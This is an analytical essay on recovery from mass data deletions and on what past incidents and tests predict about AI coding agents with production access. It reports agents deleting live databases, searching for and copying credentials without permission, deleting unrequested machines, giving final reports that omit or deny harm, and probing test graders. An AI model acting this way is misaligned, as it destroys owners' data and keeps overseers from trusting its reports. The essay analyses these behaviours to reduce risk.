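
### Sites waiting for a team

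Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 20 restoration teams, and each team takes 12 hours to restore one site before it can start another. A "team" here could also be a set of machines, or anything else that limits how many sites can be in progress. The recovery then runs in rounds:

recovery time = (number of sites ÷ number of teams, rounded up) × hours per site

Twenty sites need one round, or half a day, so Atlassian's 883 sites would need 45 rounds, or 22.5 days. The last column below is for a company that first spends four days writing software that cuts each restore to two hours.

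| Sites deleted | 20 teams, 12 hours each | 40 teams, 12 hours each | 4 days of preparation, then 20 teams, 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 days | 0.5 days | 4.1 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 1.5 days | 4.4 days |
| 300 | 7.5 days | 4 days | 5.3 days |
| 883 | 22.5 days | 11.5 days | 7.8 days |

Recovery takes the same time for any number of sites up to 20, and beyond that the time grows in step with the number of sites. A company that has only ever restored a few sites at once would not have seen a queue, and might conclude from its practice runs that it could recover in half a day.

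Restoring 100 sites is quicker by hand, but for 883 sites, writing the software first saves two weeks, although no customer gets anything back for four days. Atlassian sensibly did both at once, which restored service to the first customers on 8 April, according to its review.

Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute, which 20 teams would need almost a day to restore, so each extra minute would have added that much to the recovery. Stopping the script at the first complaint, after about 300 sites, would have shortened the recovery from 22.5 days to about eight. A limit of 20 deletions per run would have shortened it to half a day.

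Restored sites then wait to be checked. In this example the 20 teams restore 40 sites a day. If staff and customers can check only 25 a day, the 883 sites take more than 35 days, and hiring more restoration teams does not shorten that time.

The order in which sites are restored also matters, although it doesn't change when the last site returns. The first 112 sites Atlassian restored were 13% of the total but had 53% of the affected users. Restoring large customers first greatly reduces the number of people waiting, but small customers then wait longest and may have the fewest alternatives.

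The model is simple and leaves out that real sites vary in size, teams get faster with practice, and people get tired. Even so, it shows that a recovery time measured on one site is almost no help in estimating the time for hundreds unless the company also knows how many it can restore at once.

### Eleven cases that became public

Formal backups failed in seven of the eleven cases. These cases lean towards difficult recoveries, so the general failure rate is probably much lower.

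Selection can also create false patterns. Suppose accidents become public either because the backup failed or because the deletion hit a great many customers. The public cases with good backups will then mostly involve companies with a great many customers to restore, such as Atlassian. Good backups will appear to go with slow recoveries, even if they make recovery faster across all accidents. Comparisons within a single accident, such as those between the 14 Kyoto groups or Atlassian's two methods, therefore deserve more weight than comparisons between companies.

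The claims of little or no permanent loss at DigitalOcean, Atlassian and UniSuper rest on the companies' own statements. GitLab's account is easier to trust because the company kept its recovery notes in public during the work and admitted to losing data.

Some kinds of accident are almost absent from the eleven cases. Google classifies data losses by six causes, from user mistakes to disasters that destroy a site, and by whether they are wide or narrow and sudden or gradual, which makes 24 combinations. Google Music is the only clearly gradual loss among the eleven. In Google's study of its own recoveries, gradual losses were the hardest to recover from, so late detection may deserve a higher place in the ranking than one case can justify.

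That study is the closest thing here to an outside check, but it supports only part of the pattern. Its published findings cover causes and detection but not recovery times, so they can't show whether reconnection usually takes longer than copying. Bennett (2018), in *Tradeoffs in Resiliency*, drew on five years of data-integrity work across Google. She said that data varies widely in size, shape and storage technology, while "the same obstacles to recovery consistently appear". Her observation agrees with the finding that size is a poor guide, but it comes from the same company as the study.

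The Cambridge and Pantheon accidents provide a small check of a different kind, since both come from routine incident reports about losses that few outsiders would have noticed. Recovery depended in one case on a backup that staff found too late, and in the other on the time needed to rebuild empty databases. Two reports can't settle the ranking. A proper test would need recovery logs from many ordinary accidents, with separate times for noticing the loss, copying, reconnecting and checking.

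## What the cases predict for AI agents with similar access

An AI agent with a database password can do whatever a person with that password can do. The earlier accidents therefore support a prediction about agents:

1. Agents now hold credentials like those that scripts and operators held in the earlier cases.
2. Skilled operators and reviewed scripts deleted live data by mistake with those credentials, so agents will sometimes do the same.
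3. Whether the data comes back depends on which copies survive, and not on who or what deleted the original.
4. Deletions by agents should therefore end in as many ways as the earlier ones did. Some owners will be working again within hours, some will wait weeks and some will lose data for good.

Some agents have this kind of access. Replit's agent could write to a live database, and the PocketOS agent found a token that covered a whole Railway account. Nobody seems to have published what share of agents can reach production, so the argument applies to an unknown number of them.

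### The AWS outage of December 2025

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro reportedly decided that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, mainly in China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relayed this account from a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter.

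Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The newspaper had also reported a second outage, a claim Amazon called entirely false. Amazon now requires a second engineer to review production access.

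In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It mainly argued that the same faulty permissions would have let a person or any other tool cause the same outage. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have done it, but noted that an agent did. Both points are fair, and Amazon's supports the prediction because it means the credential limited how much damage was possible. But an engineer asked to make some changes might not have chosen to delete the environment first.

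The thirteen-hour outage was between DigitalOcean's and GitLab's in length. No account mentions lost customer data, so the case is evidence about how long such an outage lasts, not about permanent loss.

### Rebuilding the accidents with current models

A tired engineer may make mistakes that an agent would avoid, so accidents caused by people don't prove that agents will cause them too. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested this by rebuilding 96 publicly reported incidents as offline exercises with invented data. Nearly every exercise had a control version of the same task, without the hazard that the report blamed. They ran agents built on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek through both versions.

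In Wang and colleagues' version of the Replit deletion, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search page. The project's tests recreate a table each time they run, and they use the same database as the live site, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. Agents did this in about half the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. GitHub's automated tests destroyed its production database in much the same way in 2010. Wang and colleagues had to fill in details that the news reports left out, so the exercise is better evidence about shared databases than about what happened to Lemkin.

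Across all exercises, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, and in at most 1% of control sessions. These are not accident rates for ordinary work, because every exercise contains a trap that an agent had already fallen into. Differences between the exercises explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained 2%. Giving a different model access to the same shared database may therefore make little difference to the risk of harm.

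The causes also resemble those of the earlier cases. Of the 72 incidents in the catalogue that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker and 32 involved data loss. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and unrestricted authority (21). GitLab's engineer and Atlassian's script also acted on the wrong target.

Some accidents did not recur in the exercises. Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, each went through a code freeze exercise three times, and both asked for permission and deleted nothing. No model repeated the Kiro deletion in the cloud exercise, perhaps because reports of that deletion describe the command but little of what led to it.

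After its accident, GitLab made the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using. Wang and colleagues tried a similar measure on exercises that the models usually failed, where agents caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. They added a note to the text an agent reads after each command:

- A note that stated the hazard left the harm rate at 58% to 82%.
- A note that also stated the consequence, for example that the tests erase the live database, cut harm to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models.
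- Repeating the user's rule in the task, instead of adding a note, left harm at 67% to 80%.

A label with the server's name may therefore help a person more than it helps an agent. The weak effect of repeating a rule also fits Lemkin's experience, since his code freeze was a set of instructions.

### Measured rates of destructive actions

Developers publish safety reports, called system cards, with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, where the agent always has a safe way to finish the task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from Anthropic's test of destructive actions in production. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post, quotes OpenAI's June figures from simulations of its staff's work.

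| Test | Model | Destructive or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's production test | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated workplaces | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's simulated internal work | GPT-5.5 | 0.003% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.019% |

The highest figure is more than 8,000 times the lowest nonzero one, mostly because the tests differ. Some are designed to provoke mistakes, while the internal simulation starts from real tasks that staff gave to an agent. None of the tests counts only mass deletions. They are better for comparing models on the same test than for predicting accidents.

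Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was running, failed Anthropic's test about ten times as often as Mythos Preview. But newer models are not always safer. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved destructively about six times as often as GPT-5.5 in the internal simulation, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described it as sometimes too persistent in pursuing a user's goal. Users then complained in July 2026 that Sol had deleted their files. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius*, every reported deletion happened when the agent had full access and no sandbox to limit what it could change.

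Astra could still delete something by mistake, even though its destructive rate in OpenAI's workplace tests was zero. If OpenAI had run 300 tests, for example, a true rate of 1% could still have produced no failures. In 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. It may therefore behave differently in real work, although it still received fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded those tasks. Sol's destructive rate in the workplace tests also fell to zero when OpenAI added a policy telling agents when to ask for approval.

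Academic tests also record destructive behaviour, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026). In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), 51.3% of cases involve deleting, wiping or truncating data, but its makers selected the cases for harm.

### Cyera's count of 65 deletions

Cyera, a company that sells data security, published *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) in May 2026. It collects 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and counts 137 cases in which AI systems did real damage, including 65 in which an agent deleted data or code.

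They sorted the records with prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker, but their three categories contain 218 cases, which matches neither total. The four types of damage do add up to 137.

Some of their examples are also unreliable. A month after Railway returned PocketOS's data, Halamish and Tokarev still wrote that some of it was permanently lost. They also repeated the report of two AWS outages without mentioning Amazon's denial. Several other examples are each a single user's complaint on GitHub. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their own 253 records after checking them against more detailed sources, so a collection almost 30 times as large probably contains many errors.

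Cyera benefits from a high count, but Halamish and Tokarev reasonably point out that many companies keep such incidents private, so the true number of deletions could be well above 65. Nobody knows how many sessions agents ran in the same period, so the count cannot be turned into a rate.

Both catalogues show a steep rise in cases. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. Wang and colleagues counted 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. People also used agents more, and journalists reported on them more, so the rise is weak evidence that agents became more careless.

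### What agents change

A good backup restores the same files whether a person, a script or an agent deleted the originals. But whatever deletes the data can also destroy copies of it or delay discovery of the loss, and agents differ from scripts in some of these respects.

Speed is not one of them, since GitLab's engineer destroyed most of a database in a second or two.

Searching for credentials is new with AI agents. A script uses the credentials its author gives it, as DigitalOcean's test did, but the PocketOS agent looked for another. In a case OpenAI describes, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running, and Sol searched hidden files on one machine and copied access tokens to another without permission. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol overall (34 compared with 73), but flags for credential searching were more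 frequent for Astra. A backup that the agent's own password can't reach is still not independent if a password that can reach it is on the same computer.

Evidence about agents deleting backups is thin. At PocketOS, one request deleted the volume and hid its backups. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage servers, recorded three destructive file operations in 515 logged trials, but warns that these counts are not a risk rate. Agents deleted a live replica's data in one case and wiped a server to make it rejoin its group in another. GitLab's engineers had emptied their own replica for a similar reason.

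Agents sometimes carry on after a mistake. A user allowed Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their programs and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost, and stopped after the user objected. GitLab's engineer, by contrast, stopped his own command within seconds. Wang and colleagues attributed only two of 199 incidents to an agent's attempt to recover from an error, so such cases may be rare. Carrying on is still dangerous, because new data can overwrite what engineers need to recover.

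Agents' reports are a larger problem. In Wang and colleagues' exercises, the final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Before the monitoring system raised an alarm, GitLab's engineer had told his colleagues what he had done. An owner who relies on an agent's summary may learn of a deletion much later, as Google did with its missing songs. The remedy is to count the records with a program that the agent does not control.

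The number of agents matters because agents running the same model make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues reran the same model five times from the point just before the harmful step in each of 208 harmful sessions. They classed only 14 of the sessions as rare slips. A thousand copies of one model could easily run the same dangerous test, unlike a thousand engineers, who would not all type GitLab's command on the same night.

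### An illustrative estimate

Suppose, using invented figures, that agents run a million sessions with access that lets them delete production data, that one session in 100,000 ends in a mistaken mass deletion, and that one in ten of those deletions leaves no usable copy.

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 = 1 permanent loss

This is an average. If the accidents are independent, there is about a 37% chance of no permanent loss and a 26% chance of two or more.

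The number of losses depends equally on how many sessions companies run, how often agents wrongly delete data, and how often the owner has no usable copy. If developers make agents ten times as careful while companies run ten times as many sessions, the number of losses stays the same. The last figure is the easiest for a company to change, because it can keep usable copies without knowing anything about the model. In two of the eleven cases, Kyoto University and *The Challenge Sverige*, some owners had no usable copy of what they lost, but cases that become public are probably worse than average.

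The estimate also leaves out the other nine deletions. Their owners get the data back, but might wait hours or weeks for it.

### More deletions than a supplier can restore

If ten companies lose databases in different months, each can use its own staff, but companies that share a supplier may have to queue for its help. Suppose the supplier has the 20 restoration teams from the earlier example, which together restore 40 customers a day. At ten deletions a day, each customer gets help immediately. At 50 a day, the queue grows by ten customers a day, and after 30 days a new customer waits more than a week.

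A single fault shared by many customers' agents could create a long queue of restores at once. Suppose an agent's maker sends out a faulty update that deletes 200 customers' databases in one morning, and the supplier needs five days to restore them all. If deleted data expires after 48 hours, the supplier will have restored only 80 customers' databases by then, and the other 120 customers could lose their data even though usable copies existed that morning.

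The supplier can avoid this by suspending the expiry as soon as it sees the queue, or by letting customers undo deletions themselves. The second option needs no restoration team, but it works only if the supplier keeps the deleted data in its original form.

### Reasons to expect less harm

People may still cause more losses than agents. Eight of the eleven cases involved no agent, and software bugs were the most common cause of losses in Google's study of its own recoveries. An agent should be compared with the person who would otherwise do the same job. If people deleted production data by mistake in one session in 50,000, an agent that did so in one in 100,000 would halve the risk per session. Nobody has published reliable figures for either rate. Agents could still cause more losses in total if their low cost leads companies to run many more privileged sessions.

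Agents could also shorten recovery by writing and running programs for work such as Pixar's comparison of files and Atlassian's replacement of identifiers, with many agents working at once. This would help most with reconnecting and checking data, which caused some of the longest delays in the ranking of factors. It would have helped GitLab less, because slow disks limited the copying.

An agent that repairs a production database needs permission to change it, and perhaps access to the last good copy. *InfraBench* reports 22 flagged attempts to probe the system that scored the agents, 19 of them during a database recovery task. An agent that looks for a way to pass a check may leave the data wrong. The safest arrangement is for agents to work on a duplicate and for someone else to check it.

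Delayed deletion, which Railway and Google have both extended, is the strongest reason for optimism. It works regardless of how the mistake happened, as long as someone notices before the delay ends, but it does not protect the tables inside a database.

Requiring a person's approval can prevent some deletions. Cyera estimated that requiring confirmation for irreversible actions would have prevented most of its 344 cases, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. When Wang and colleagues required confirmation in exercises, the five models caused no harm in 135 sessions. However, GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. The user approving the actions was simulated and allowed only what the task had asked for. Real people get tired of approving requests, and Atlassian's reviewers approved a script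 with the wrong identifiers.

### Harm that no backup can reverse

Engineers can recover deleted data because a copy of a file is as good as the original. This isn't true of most things outside software, so the recoveries at PocketOS and Atlassian don't show whether people could undo an agent's physical mistakes. If an agent deleted a patient's record, the hospital could restore it, but that would not undo a wrong dose given in the meantime.

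Some harm inside software is also permanent. Some Sidekick customers received strangers' photos, and restoring a database cannot undo that exposure or make leaked passwords secret again. Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer of $441,000, which cannot be reversed without the recipient's cooperation. Halamish and Tokarev include self-driving taxis that stopped together and stranded their passengers, who could not get the lost time back.

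### Predictions that later incidents could refute

If the argument is right, these predictions should hold:

1. Owners with a working copy that the agent could not reach will nearly always get that data back, and owners without one usually won't. Several cases in which intact independent copies proved useless would count strongly against the argument.
2. An agent that deletes hundreds of customers from a shared system will cause an outage of more than a week, unless the supplier has a soft delete or has rehearsed a recovery on that scale. A supplier that restores them within a day without either would refute this.
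3. By the end of 2028, at least one owner will publicly report discovering an agent's deletion only after the waiting period had expired, because the agent had reported success. If nobody does, false reports probably matter less in practice than in tests.
4. In the same period, one faulty update or shared setting will lead agents to delete data at dozens of organisations within a day. This is the least certain prediction, since companies configure their agents differently and many limit their access.
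5. Public reports of deletions by agents will continue to rise through 2027, even if newer models do better in developers' tests, because companies will run many more sessions. If reports fall while use grows and journalists remain interested, safer models and delayed deletion are probably reducing the harm faster than new sessions add to it.
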